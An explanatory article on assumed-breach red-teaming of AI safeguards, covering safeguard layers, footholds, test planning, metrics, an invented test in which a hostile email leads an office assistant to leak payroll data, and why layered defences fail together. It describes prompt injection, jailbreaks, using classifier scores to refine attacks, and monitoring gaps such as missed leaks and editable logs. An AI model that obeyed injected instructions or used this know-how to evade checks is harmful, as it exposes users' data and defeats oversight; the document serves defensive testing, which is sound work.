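# Assumed-breach red-teaming of AI safeguards

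## What is an assumed-breach test of AI safeguards?

An assumed-breach test is a security exercise in which the testers receive part of an attacker's access at the start and then find out which of the remaining defences hold. Suppose an office assistant that runs on a language model reads an employee's email, searches the company's files and sends replies, and a filter screens incoming messages for attacks. In an assumed-breach test, the testers put a malicious message straight into the assistant's inbox, as if the filter had missed it, rather than trying to get it through the filter. They then check whether the assistant follows the instructions in the message. If it does, they check whether it can open the payroll folder and send the contents to an outside address, and whether anybody notices.

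The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, describes much the same attack, in which an email from a stranger carries hidden instructions and the agent collects sensitive messages and forwards them to the attacker. According to the brief, the same attack does limited harm to an agent with narrow permissions in an isolated environment, and far more to one with broad access to files and stored passwords. In security, the *blast radius* is everything an attacker can reach or damage from a given starting point. An assumed-breach test gives testers a chosen starting point, called a *foothold*, and measures its blast radius.

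### The layers of a deployed system

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the British government body that tests advanced models, defines misuse safeguards as technical interventions by developers that prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions. That definition casts the user as the attacker. The office assistant also faces strangers who write to its user, so a *safeguard* in the wider sense is any technical measure meant to stop an AI system from producing or doing something harmful, whoever is behind the attempt. A deployed system usually has several, and each one that an attack must pass in turn is a *layer*. The usual ones are these:

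- Refusal training: the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests and to disregard instructions from sources that it should not obey.
- Input and output classifiers: separate models score what goes into the system and what comes out, and block whatever they judge harmful.
- Tool permissions: ordinary software outside the model checks each action against the tools, files and recipients that the system may use.
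- Sandbox: the agent works in an isolated computing environment from which it can reach only certain files and network addresses.
- Monitoring: automated systems or staff search the record of conversations and actions for signs of an attack, often after the event.
- Account enforcement: the provider restricts or bans customers whose use breaks its rules.

Few attacks encounter all six safeguards. A person who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon never encounters the sandbox. The hijacked office assistant runs under an innocent employee's account, so a ban would punish the employee without stopping the attacker from writing to someone else.

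### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and attack success rate

A *jailbreak* is an input, usually written by the user, that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A *prompt injection* is a set of instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, which the system then follows as if they came from its user. The terms can overlap, because the Frontier Model Forum and NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* also use "direct" prompt injection to mean hostile instructions typed in by the user. The distinction is still useful because, as NVIDIA notes, an attacker who is also the user usually affects only their own session, while a poisoned document can affect everyone whose assistant reads it.

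OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories. A filter could learn to spot a cruder injection, such as a command to disregard all earlier instructions.

Testers usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts, or of test requests, on which the attack reaches its goal. The choice between attempts and requests can change the result a good deal. VentureBeat took an example from the system card, the technical document that accompanies a model, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Against an agent that operates a graphical interface, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, at least one had succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with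 them. If every attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, eight would have been enough to pass 78.6%. The test scenarios probably varied widely, with some failing within a few attempts and others resisting nearly all of them.

The rate also depends on what the testers count as success. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents, counts an attack as successful if the model reveals a planted secret, outputs a particular forbidden marker or selects a forbidden action. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) counts an injection as successful if the agent makes a call that is not in its own plan for the task, or corrupts a value that the plan uses. A system can also achieve a low rate by refusing many requests, since one that refuses half its legitimate work will refuse many attacks too. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) therefore recommends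 reporting task performance alongside attack outcomes, together with the versions, permissions, computing budget and exact trust boundary.

### Where "assume breach" comes from

A penetration test is an authorised, simulated attack in which hired hackers look for weaknesses in a computer system before criminals find them. Red-teaming is the broader practice of having a group play the adversary, often without warning the defenders. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) trace the "red" in the name to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. They credit the US National Security Agency with pioneering red teams in computing in the 1980s, to assess the security of classified systems.

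"Assume breach" is a later idea about where to direct such exercises. Microsoft's cloud documentation describes it as a mindset of treating every application, service, identity and network, inside the company or outside, as insecure and already compromised, and expecting a major security event to happen eventually. Microsoft says it adopted the strategy because many organisations across the industry were suffering breaches despite all their attempts at prevention, not because of a breach of its own cloud services. It concluded that detection and response needed investment as well as prevention.

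Microsoft puts this into practice with two teams. A full-time red team attacks the company's live infrastructure without the engineering or operations staff knowing, and a blue team has to notice the intrusion, establish its extent, evict the intruder and recover. Customers' data is off limits, and afterwards each team discloses everything to the other. Shinder (2016), in *Updated Microsoft Cloud Red Team White Paper*, described these exercises as a way to evaluate the company's "Assume Breach readiness". "Assume breach" is also the third design principle in Microsoft's "zero trust" approach to security. According to Microsoft's *What changes after compromise recovery?*, the principle means keeping the blast radius small and preventing lateral movement (the attacker's progress from one machine or account to the next) by dividing up access to the network.

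On this account, Microsoft's red team still breaks in itself. Commercial testing firms offer a version in which the tester starts with access. In *Assumed Breach*, a talk for the security training organisation SANS, Medin (2022) proposed placing the tester on the client's systems with the rights of an authorised user, to imitate a compromised machine or a rogue insider. The tester then goes after the data and processes that the business depends on, skipping the "slow (and costly) initial access".

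*Assumed Breach* (Lang, 2024), a post for the testing firm TrustedSec, explains why entry became slow and costly. Software that watches each computer for suspicious behaviour got good enough to catch red teams that were used to succeeding easily. The teams first asked for more time so they could be stealthier, but not every client can afford months of testing. TrustedSec therefore starts with access already granted and tests a particular scenario from there. An ordinary internal penetration test instead looks for as many weaknesses as possible on as many machines as possible.

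Two of the firm's seven scenarios show how much time granting access saves. In one, the client approves the testers' software in advance so that the employee's computer lets it run, and the test needs at least two weeks. In a stealthier version, the testers must get their own software past the computer's defences, and the test needs at least three weeks. Lang will not accept a spare laptop with a generic login for the stealthier test, because the foothold has to resemble a real intruder's, and attackers learn a great deal from the traces of somebody's daily work.

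Neither Medin nor Lang offers a measured comparison, and both work for firms that sell offensive testing. Still, their point about limited hours is hard to dispute for organisations with decent outer defences, the ones Lang has in mind.

An assumed-breach test makes this saving by starting the attacker past one or more layers, so it shows what the remaining layers do after that failure, but not how likely the skipped layers are to fail. An *end-to-end test* starts the attacker outside and makes him pass every layer of the complete system, so it gives direct evidence about whether a real attack would succeed.

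### What carries over to AI, and what does not

The same reasoning applies easily to AI. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) compares the model inside an agent to a process that an operating system does not trust. The process may request anything, but the surrounding system decides what it gets. Assuming a breach is also realistic. The AI Security Institute's first trends report found that safeguards were improving but that every system the institute tested could still be bypassed in some way, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*.

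Developers also cannot fix every weakness they find. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) observe that small code changes can often fix a vulnerability in conventional software, while many well-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix. Researchers have studied adversarial examples (inputs, such as altered images, that cause a model to misclassify them) for over a decade, with little progress in making models robust to them. Some problems in conventional computing are also hard to fix, such as Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors. The industry deals with Spectre by blocking known attacks, making others harder to carry out and adding further layers of defense. Sinha and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI.

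The analogy is less exact for the foothold, which in a network is an account or a machine but in an AI system may be a piece of text. Testers can also start from other kinds of access. Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025) attributes the difference to natural language, through which agents receive instructions and data mixed together much more than ordinary software does. An attacker who wants such a foothold in the office assistant needs only the employee's email address, not a stolen password. This foothold can also be harder to remove. An administrator can disable a stolen account, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that an injected instruction may persist in an agent's memory, spread to other agents and resurface in later tasks.

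The defences behind the foothold also differ. Permissions are fixed rules, so a correctly configured mail system that rejects outside recipients will reject them every time. A model's refusals are probabilistic, so the same message may fail once and work the next time, and rewording it can change the odds. *AgentSecBench* describes the model as a "randomized component", and OpenAI has conceded, in a statement that VentureBeat quoted, that the nature of prompt injection makes "deterministic security guarantees challenging".

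A tester who finds that a permission blocks an action can record the result and move on, but a single refusal from a model shows little. The tester has to repeat the attack, vary it and report how often it succeeds. Multiplying the success rates for several model-based layers would also be a mistake, because a message that gets past one model may well get past the next.

### Two kinds of red team, and a name that few use

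A test that begins with a sentence in an email and ends at a file server requires expertise in both AI and conventional security, but specialists in the two fields have mostly worked apart. In the systematic review that Sinha and colleagues draw on, all 99 papers about AI red teams reported an attack on an AI component, but none reported scanning, vulnerability analysis or the exploitation of conventional software. None of the 69 papers about cyber red teams reported exploiting an AI component. Published papers may understate what company teams do in private, but Majumdar and colleagues also criticize AI red-teaming for concentrating on individual models and neglecting the larger systems in which people use them.

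Sinha and colleagues want the two fields to merge, since attackers target the weakest part of a system, whatever kind of component it is. They also report the opposing view that AI is fundamentally different from software and that borrowed rules would hold back a field that is still changing quickly. The case for merging looks strong for assumed-breach testing, because the failure testers assume is often in the model, while many of the layers they then examine are conventional software.

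The divide may also help explain why the vocabulary has only partly crossed over. Microsoft applies "assume breach" to AI by name, as the principle that designers should make AI systems resilient to prompt injection, data poisoning (the planting of bad training data) and lateral movement. NVIDIA's guiding principle is "Assume prompt injection", and the security firm Sophos advises practitioners to "assume breach of the LLM", the language model. All three are advice on how to build or defend a system, whereas *Parallax* (2026) names a test, "Assume-Compromise Evaluation", in which the testers bypass the model and send harmful actions straight to the software that is supposed to block them.

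Much other work fits the definition without using any such name. *AgentSecBench* gives the attacker influence over retrieved documents and tool outputs from the start, and calls this a threat model. AI developers often have no term for giving testers an *unsafeguarded model*, a version without refusal training or without its surrounding filters. In those cases, outsiders are the ones describing the test as "assumed breach", a term borrowed from network security.

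## How is such a test run, and what access does the tester start with?

Before an assumed-breach test begins, someone has to decide what access the testers start with. This choice determines which real event the test imitates and which layers of safeguards its results cover, so the results are hard to use if the starting access is described vaguely.

Network testers have long had to choose what access to start with. A course on FedVTE, a US government cybersecurity training platform, describes the internal test in the federal guide to security testing. The tester takes the identity of a trusted insider, or of an attacker who has already got past the outer defences, and demonstrates the damage such a person could do. Both of these testers start inside a network, but on an AI system the foothold can also be a paragraph in the model's *context* (the text it processes as it works), or knowledge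 of how close a filter came to blocking a request.

### The kinds of foothold

Seven kinds of foothold cover most of what testers might want to start with.

| Foothold | Real event it stands for | What is left to test |
|---|---|---|
| One layer switched off | An attack gets past that layer, or a faulty update disables it | Every other layer |
| An unsafeguarded model | A jailbreak that works on any request, or thieves who copy the model and train its refusals away | Any filters still running, monitoring and account enforcement; after a theft, none of the developer's layers |
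| Sight of classifier scores, or of which layer blocked a request | A leak, or an error message that gives too much away | Every layer, against a better-informed attacker |
| Hostile text already in an agent's context | A filter misses a malicious email or web page | The model's training to disregard such text, permissions, sandbox, outbound filters, monitoring |
| A stolen account or a trusted-access account | A customer loses a password, or a vetted customer turns dishonest | Refusals and whichever classifiers apply to that account, monitoring, account enforcement |
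| Code running inside the sandbox | An agent installs a poisoned software package, or a hijacked agent writes harmful code | The sandbox's walls, its network rules, monitoring |
| An insider's access to infrastructure | A dishonest employee, or an intruder with an employee's password | Internal access controls, logging, protection of stored data and of the model itself |

Switching off a layer is usually the easiest of these, since it may only require changing settings. Anthropic has supplied outside testers with several configurations of one system for comparisons of this kind. But the results can be misleading. A real attacker has to disguise a harmful request to get it past an input classifier, so the layers behind the classifier receive the disguised version too. With the classifier off, testers can send the request undisguised. The next layer might easily catch the undisguised request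 but miss the disguised one, or the disguise might confuse the model so badly that its answer is useless. Testers can avoid this problem by using attacks that have already beaten the classifier when it was on.

An unsafeguarded model can represent either a stolen model or one with a jailbreak so general that it answers anything. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, explains that developers guard a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves, because somebody who has them can often remove safeguards with a little further training. Thieves would run their copy on their own machines, without filters or monitoring, so a test of the theft case measures how much harm they could do rather than which layer would stop them. An attacker using a jailbreak is still a customer of the provider, so the classifiers,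 monitoring and bans around the model remain in place and can be tested. Testers who want to study the jailbreak case should therefore leave those layers running.

Letting the tester see how the defences respond gives him information rather than access. An attacker who sees only that a request failed learns little from it. If he can see that one wording scored 0.93 for harmfulness and another 0.88, he can build on the lower-scoring one and improve his attack step by step. Knowing which layer blocked a request also helps him decide whether to change the wording or the account. This foothold leaves every layer in place, so it suits developers who suspect that their safeguards depend on secrecy.

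Hostile text in the model's context is the foothold most specific to AI. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that helps a company's security staff sort alerts. An attacker plants instructions in material that the assistant later looks up, and the assistant downgrades a serious incident so that no human analyst sees it. A conventional penetration test, which looks for unauthorised access, would find none here and could give the company a clean report.

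Hostile text pasted straight into the model's input may differ in position and formatting from text that arrives in a real email. The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a guide from a community of security specialists, recommends a dedicated test interface that sends hostile text along the same route as any other untrusted material. For systems that look up documents before answering, the guide recommends that testers put the text in a document, add the document through the normal process and confirm that a search returns it before checking whether the model obeys. Otherwise, testers could conclude that the model resisted the text when the search had never found the document.

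Some accounts give more access than others. A stolen ordinary account gets the thief past identity checks, but the usual classifiers still screen every request. A trusted-access account belongs to a vetted customer, such as a security researcher, for whom the provider has relaxed some of those classifiers. If that customer turns dishonest, monitoring may be the main safeguard left.

Once an attacker has code running in the sandbox, the model's good behaviour no longer protects anything, so testers can replace the model with a script. An insider may also have access to the stored data behind the system. In one such test, described by the OWASP AI Exchange, testers receive read access to a *vector store*, as if they had stolen its password or a backup. A vector store is a database that holds documents as lists of numbers so that a model can search them by meaning. The testers try to reconstruct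 the original text from these numbers. The system's model takes no part in this test, so its refusals cannot affect the result.

### Planning the test

There is no agreed standard for assumed-breach tests of AI systems, but most of the steps have precedents in bank testing, government guides or general guidance on testing AI.

The tester first maps the system's layers. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), from a security laboratory at the Chinese company Tencent, divides an agent into infrastructure, the tools and protocols it uses, its behaviour and the model itself. Listing these layers, which are not themselves safeguards, helps a tester notice where a needed safeguard is missing. The layers also require different kinds of evidence. A scanner can establish that a server runs a software version with a known flaw, but resistance to jailbreaks is statistical, so judging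 it takes many attempts.

The map should show what each layer depends on. Two filters may run on the same classifier. Monitoring may rely on a log that the agent can edit, which is why the OWASP AI Exchange has testers verify that an agent under attack cannot suppress or alter its logs. Some entries may not be layers at all. If only a sentence in the *system prompt* (the developer's standing instructions to the model) stops an assistant from emailing strangers, an injection that overrides the model's instructions also overrides that rule. The testers should also check that each safeguard works in ordinary use, so that they don't mistake one that was already broken for one that failed under attack.

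Once they have the map, the testers write a *breach hypothesis*, which states what has already gone wrong, who is exploiting it, and which of the remaining layers should stop them. The hypothesis needs to be specific enough for a test to disprove. "The assistant is secure against injection" is too vague. A testable version is "If a hostile email reaches the assistant, permissions and the outbound filter will keep payroll data inside the company, and staff will know of the attack within an hour." *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety and security in AI agents, recommends writing down whether the attacker is an insider or an outsider, which tools the attacker has, what social engineering the testers may use, and what counts as success.

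Granting the foothold involves some paperwork, and banks have the most developed procedures for it. The European Central Bank runs TIBER-EU, a framework under which hired red teams attack financial institutions' live systems. A red team that gets stuck may receive a "leg-up", meaning information or access that lets it continue. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) requires the test plan to set out in advance what each leg-up consists of, who will grant it, by when and how. The institution's control team and the test manager must both agree before the red team uses one.

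Assumed-breach testers get their foothold at the start, without first trying to break in, whereas a leg-up usually comes later in a test. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) reserves leg-ups for testers who cannot advance by themselves and have no reasonable alternative, including when they run out of time. Recording the help given matters even more in an assumed-breach test, because otherwise readers cannot tell whether an attack worked from outside or began halfway in. For an AI system, the record should include the exact model version, the safeguard layers that were off, the accounts and permissions granted, and the point at which any hostile text entered.

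Testers also need to set the goal before the first trial. TIBER-EU calls its goals "flags", which are specific targets on specific systems. Testers are more tempted to choose the goal afterwards with AI, because a model under pressure will eventually produce something odd that they could present as a success. Allahbakhsh and colleagues guard against this by requiring a feasible path for the attacker, a defined threat model, observable behaviour that the AI governs, and a violation of something the system is meant to achieve. An ordinary mistake by a model meets few of these conditions. Planted data makes success easier to judge, because a fake record with a unique marker arriving at the testers' own address shows that the data got out.

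### Running the trials

*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), the federal guide behind the FedVTE course, suggests reducing the risk of a test by logging everything the testers do, working outside office hours and attacking a duplicate of the live system. A duplicate is particularly useful when the tester's starting access involves switching off a safeguard, because doing that on the live system would make it more dangerous for as long as the test lasts. The duplicate must match the original for the results to be informative, so the OWASP AI Exchange specifies the same model versions, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as in production.

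*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* describes another arrangement, *shadow mode*, in which the agent works on real inputs but a block prevents it from changing anything outside. Shadow mode is meant for observing ordinary work, so an assumed-breach tester who uses it has to place the block carefully. If the block stops an email before it reaches the outbound filter, the tester learns only that the assistant tried to send it. If the block comes after the filter, the tester also learns whether the filter let the email through.

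The testers then attack the next layer with all the others running. Testing a layer alone is simpler, and some questions require it. For example, the OWASP AI Exchange has testers check tool permissions by bypassing the model and sending forbidden calls directly to the software that enforces the permissions. Otherwise, weak permissions could go unnoticed because a cautious model never made those calls. But a layer can behave differently when the others are running. An alert from one may lead staff to shut down the whole system, and an error message from another may give the attacker a hint. Testing a layer both ways can show whether it stops attacks itself or only appeared to because of other circumstances.

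The guide applies the same logic to document search. A search tool that returns passages the user has no right to see has failed, even if the model leaves them out of its answer, because the passages have already crossed the boundary meant to contain them. Scoring only the final answer would miss this failure, which a later change of model could expose.

Testers need to repeat each attack and run some attacks over several messages. Sending one hostile message at a time reveals little about how a model handles a long conversation, in which a request can change gradually. The OWASP AI Exchange therefore recommends running single-message and multi-message attacks separately. It also has testers state beforehand which parts of the system they will cover and how thoroughly, and report whatever they left out as a finding. That rule suits assumed-breach testing because these tests always leave out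 the layers in front of the foothold.

### What to measure

In an assumed-breach test, the attack success rate applies only to attackers who already have the access the tester was given. An outsider would succeed less often, unless the skipped layers stop nothing. The rate is also an average, so it may not show that one wording works nearly every time while dozens of others never do. A real attacker who finds that wording will reuse it. The rate doesn't measure the severity of each success either. A system that leaks a harmless file in half of its trials scores worse than one that leaks payroll data in 2% of them. The OWASP AI Exchange warns against dismissing high-impact outcomes simply because testers seldom saw them.

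*Time to detection* runs from the attacker's first hostile action to when a person or system able to respond recognises an attack. The OWASP AI Exchange allows a successful attack to count as a pass if it raises an alert and the response comes fast enough to limit the harm. The ECB likewise has its red teams judge whether the institution's detection was adequate. But an attack nobody notices has no detection time, so an average covers only the noticed attacks and makes the defenders look quicker than they are. Staff who know a test is under way will also look harder than usual. Ten minutes may be fast against a human intruder who is still reading directory listings but far too slow to stop an agent that can copy a folder in seconds.

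*Time to containment* runs from the same first action until the attacker can reach nothing more. Subtracting the time to detection gives the time staff took to respond. Time to containment is often the hardest measure to obtain, because staff may have no reason to respond to trouble on a duplicate system, and responding on the live system interrupts real work. Containment does not include recovery. Suspending the office assistant stops it from sending more files, but does not bring back those already sent or remove a hostile instruction from its stored memory.

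Testers can estimate the blast radius by listing everything the foothold's permissions allow, or by recording what the attackers reached in the trials. The permissions list tends to be too long because it includes files no attacker would find, and it also misses any access the permissions were not supposed to allow. The trial record is too short, since a few weeks of attempts rarely uncover everything an attacker could reach. Comparing the two is worthwhile, and an item that appears only in the trial record deserves immediate attention. Neither list shows how serious the damage is. The OWASP AI Exchange ranks findings about agents by how much an agent can do without approval, whether the attack persists between sessions, whether it can spread to other agents and whether anybody can undo the harm.

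### Replaying the chain, repairing and retesting

Once an attack has succeeded from the assumed foothold, the testers run it against the complete system from outside, without the access they were given. It may fail there, for example because the input filter blocks the wording that worked on the model. The finding still matters, since a later attacker may find wording that gets past the filter, but the result affects how urgently the developer needs to act.

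Repairs should address the cause of the failure, which may not be where the failure appeared. Scarfone and colleagues recommend a root-cause analysis after every assessment, and note that the weakness may lie in an organisation's procedures as much as in its technology. Updating the filter to recognise a successful injection message is the quickest repair, but also the weakest, because it strengthens the layer that the test assumed had failed and leaves everything behind it unchanged.

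A retest with only the original attack would reward that shortcut, so the testers also need new attacks. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) take a similar precaution in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, in their design for a hypothetical developer. The developer may patch holes that the red team finds, as it would in normal operation, but does not otherwise train its safeguards on the red team's attempts, because that could produce safeguards that stop that red team but not other attackers.

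The final report should let somebody else repeat the test. Allahbakhsh and colleagues recommend that it include the attacker's capabilities, the behaviour induced, the success rate or the conditions for reproducing the behaviour, the objective affected, the impact on operations and the recommended fix. An assumed-breach report must also include the record of the tester's starting foothold.

### Where the procedure fits in the UK institute's five principles

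Developers can run such a test as part of a broader evaluation of their safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, published in February 2025 with a template for developers to fill in, proposes five principles that can also be followed as steps. They concern misuse by users, but the same order works for other attackers.

The first step is to state the safeguard requirements. The AI Security Institute suggests turning rules for users into requirements for the safeguards. For example, a ban on using the model for malicious cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from doing so. The statement should also name the threat actors, the attacker's goal and any assumptions, including the assumed breach.

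Next, the developer sets out a safeguards plan, which includes the map of layers and their dependencies. The institute distinguishes three kinds of safeguards. System safeguards stop someone with access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, access safeguards keep threat actors from gaining access, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two working over time. The principles don't cover safeguards against theft of the model, so a test that imitates stolen weights needs a security plan from elsewhere.

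In the third step, the developer documents evidence that the safeguards are sufficient. Red-teaming can serve as evidence whether it tests all the safeguards together or individual components, so the institute's framework allows results from tests that begin from a foothold. The trials, measures and replay all belong in this step. Developers can add automated tests and fixed sets of harmful requests, and the institute wants third parties either to gather the evidence or to assess it.

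The fourth step is to plan regular assessments, because new jailbreaks can weaken safeguards that were adequate at launch. Retesting after a repair covers part of this, but the plan also calls for scheduled tests even when nothing seems to have gone wrong.

Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the assessment plan are enough. This step has no equivalent in the assumed-breach procedure, and it also requires estimating how often the skipped layers will fail.

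Clymer and colleagues, some of whom are members of the AI Security Institute, work through the five steps for a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which introduces their work, gives a practical reason to test components separately, since testing every safeguard at once is often too difficult. For example, if the provider keeps banning the red team's accounts, the testers spend most of their time opening new ones rather than looking for jailbreaks.

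The hypothetical developer therefore turns bans off in its main evaluation. Whenever the system would have banned the red-teamers, it notifies them and adds a penalty to their recorded time. A separate team works out the size of the penalty by trying to get past the identity checks that stop a banned user from returning. Experts then adjust the figure for methods that the team cannot legally use. The main evaluation has the same structure as an assumed-breach test, with one layer of safeguards off and the rest on, though Clymer and colleagues do not use that term.

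They measure the attacker's time instead of a success rate. Suppose that a novice with an unsafeguarded model would make *Q* requests a day. Then *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. With safeguards, he also spends *E*(*r*) days evading them. If *p* is the probability that his project succeeds after a given number of days, the effect of the safeguards is:

$$p_{post}(r/Q + E(r)) = p_{pre}(r/Q)$$

With the safeguarded assistant, the novice gets just as far, but later. In an invented example, a project that needs 60 requests at two a day takes 30 days without safeguards. If evading the safeguards adds a total of 45 days, the novice reaches the same chance of success on day 75. The developer works out the remaining risk by comparing that time with an estimate of how long such people persist before giving up.

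Someone deciding whether to release a product can interpret a figure of 75 days more easily than a 6% success rate. But this measure relies on the strong assumptions that the novice makes the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards, and that the time he loses to bans can simply be added to the time he spends on jailbreaks. In practice, he might lose more than time to a ban, for instance if the provider uses his banned account to find and patch his best jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues describe their model as simple, with highly uncertain inputs, and say that such a safety case is hard to make where a few requests would be enough to cause serious harm. That limitation applies to the office assistant, since one successful email could be enough to lose the payroll.

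### An invented example: testing the email assistant

This example and its numbers are invented. A company uses the office assistant from the previous section and has added a second filter, which screens outgoing messages. Permissions keep the assistant out of the payroll folder, and a monitoring system searches the assistant's record of actions for signs of an attack.

The test uses the breach hypothesis about payroll data and the one-hour limit. The testers work on a duplicate of the mail system, and its alerts go to the security staff on their normal shift. They put a payroll file with 120 made-up employees in the payroll folder. The recorded foothold is a hostile email placed in the assistant's context as if the incoming filter had missed it. The attacker succeeds if any fake record reaches an outside address the testers control. The testers write ten versions of the email and run each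 ten times, for 100 trials.

In 60 trials the assistant ignores the email. In the other 40 it tries to obey. In 25 of these it goes to the payroll folder, lacks permission to open it, and gives up. In the remaining 15 it searches the employee's mailbox, finds a copy of the payroll file that a colleague once sent as an attachment, and tries to forward it. The outbound filter stops nine of those messages, and six get out.

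| Layer | Harmful actions that reached it | Actions blocked | Median minutes to detection | Data reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | 40 | 25 | No alert | None |
| Outbound filter | 15 | 9 | 2 | 120 records read, none sent |
| Monitoring | 6 | 0 | 68 | 120 records sent outside |

The last two columns describe the trials that ended at that layer. Monitoring blocks nothing because it works after the event.

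From this foothold, the attack succeeds 6% of the time. But five of the six successes came from the same version of the email, which worked in half of its ten trials, so an attacker who happened to use that version would succeed far more often.

The permissions worked as designed and blocked every attempt to open the payroll folder. The data leaked because there was a copy in a mailbox that the assistant was allowed to read, so a blast radius calculated from the folder's permissions would have left out the payroll data. Each of the 25 refusals was also a strong sign that something had hijacked the assistant, but the permissions software only logged them without alerting anyone.

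Monitoring raised alerts for four of the six leaks, after 20, 35, 61 and 75 minutes, and missed the other two throughout the 24 hours that the testers watched. The median detection time is 68 minutes if the two missed leaks are counted as longer than 24 hours. Leaving them out would lower the median to 48 minutes and suggest that the company had met its one-hour limit, when four of the six leaks had exceeded it. After each alert, staff needed about 25 more minutes to suspend the assistant. Suspending it limited what else the attacker could take, but the payroll records had left in the first minute.

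For the replay, the testers send the most successful version from an outside address 20 times. The incoming filter stops 17, and one of the three that get through ends with the payroll records outside the company. One success in 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%, but it shows that an outsider could complete the whole attack.

The company makes three repairs. The assistant now needs the employee's approval to send an attachment to a new address, refused permissions trigger an immediate alert, and the assistant can no longer search old attachments. The company also improves the incoming filter, but the retest still bypasses it. The testers repeat the original 100 trials, then run 100 more with ten new versions of the email, and no records leak. A system that leaks in 3% of trials would still complete 100 trials without a leak about one time in 20. That calculation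 assumes the trials are independent, but ten runs of the same email are not, so the trials with new versions provide weaker evidence than 100 independent trials would.

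## Why do layered safeguards fail together?

Developers stack safeguards in the hope that each layer will catch what the previous one missed. The usual argument for this rests on a short piece of arithmetic. Let $m_i$ be the probability that layer $i$ misses an attack, and suppose the layers miss attacks independently, so that a miss by one says nothing about whether another will miss too. The probability that an attack gets past all $n$ layers is then

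$$P(\text{all fail}) = m_1 \times m_2 \times \dots \times m_n$$

If three layers fail independently and each misses 5% of attacks, together they let through 0.0125%, or one attack in 8,000. A fourth such layer would make it one in 160,000. Under the same assumption, a developer could reach any level of safety by adding enough mediocre layers. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) notes that this reasoning would also allow engineers to build arbitrarily reliable machines out of arbitrarily unreliable parts. It calls such claims "largely mathematical curiosities" because complete independence rarely, if ever, occurs in practice.

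The correct formula makes no assumption about independence. If $F_i$ is the event that layer $i$ fails to stop the attack, and the vertical bar means "given that", then for three layers

$$P(F_1, F_2, F_3) = P(F_1) \times P(F_2 \mid F_1) \times P(F_3 \mid F_1, F_2)$$

The term $P(F_1)$ is layer 1's miss rate over everything attackers send. $P(F_2 \mid F_1)$ is the share of attacks that layer 2 misses among those that layer 1 missed, and $P(F_3 \mid F_1, F_2)$ is the share that layer 3 misses among those that got past both. These last two are *conditional failure rates*, which equal the layers' ordinary miss rates only if the layers are independent.

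The 6% success rate in the invented test of the office assistant is the product of the failure rates of the assistant (40%), the permissions (37.5%) and the outbound filter (40%). The filter's 40% miss rate applies only to messages from an assistant that had already found a way around the permissions. If the company had instead measured the filter's miss rate on a general collection of suspicious messages, the product could have been badly wrong.

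A safeguard layer can be more likely to fail when other layers have already failed, even if separate teams built the layers and shared no code. Software engineers explained why in the 1980s.

### Why hard attacks get past several layers

The engineers were studying *N-version programming*, in which several teams separately write a program to the same specification. A computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), the idea dates from 1978, and supporters expected the teams to make different mistakes, so the correct versions would outvote a faulty one.

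In the NASA memorandum *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed that versions of a program can fail together even if the teams writing them never communicate. Their argument depends on some inputs being harder to handle than others. They imagined a large population of programmers who might have written the program, and defined $\theta$ for each input as the proportion whose program would get that input wrong.

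The argument also applies to safeguards if $\theta$ is the probability that a given kind of layer misses a particular attack. A crude attack that almost any filter would catch has a $\theta$ near zero. Suppose two teams build layers of this kind without any contact, and each attack has the same $\theta$ for both layers.

Averaged over all attacks, each layer has a miss rate of $E[\theta]$, the mean difficulty. For any one attack, nothing connects the two layers, so the probability that both miss it is $\theta \times \theta$, or $\theta^2$. Averaging that over all attacks gives $E[\theta^2]$. The variance of a quantity, which measures how widely it varies, is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean. Rearranging that definition gives Eckhardt and Lee's result:

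$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term on the right is the result of simple multiplication, and the variance is the error in that result. If every attack is equally hard to catch, the variance is zero. Otherwise it is positive, and simple multiplication understates the danger.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. The two conditions are equally likely, and the same one applies to both coins on each toss. Each coin therefore lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails together 26% of the time rather than 25%, even though neither coin affects the other.

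The effect is much larger when difficulty varies more. Suppose that each layer misses 90% of attacks only 1% of the time, but misses the remaining 10% of attacks 41% of the time. Overall, each layer misses

$$0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.41 = 0.05$$

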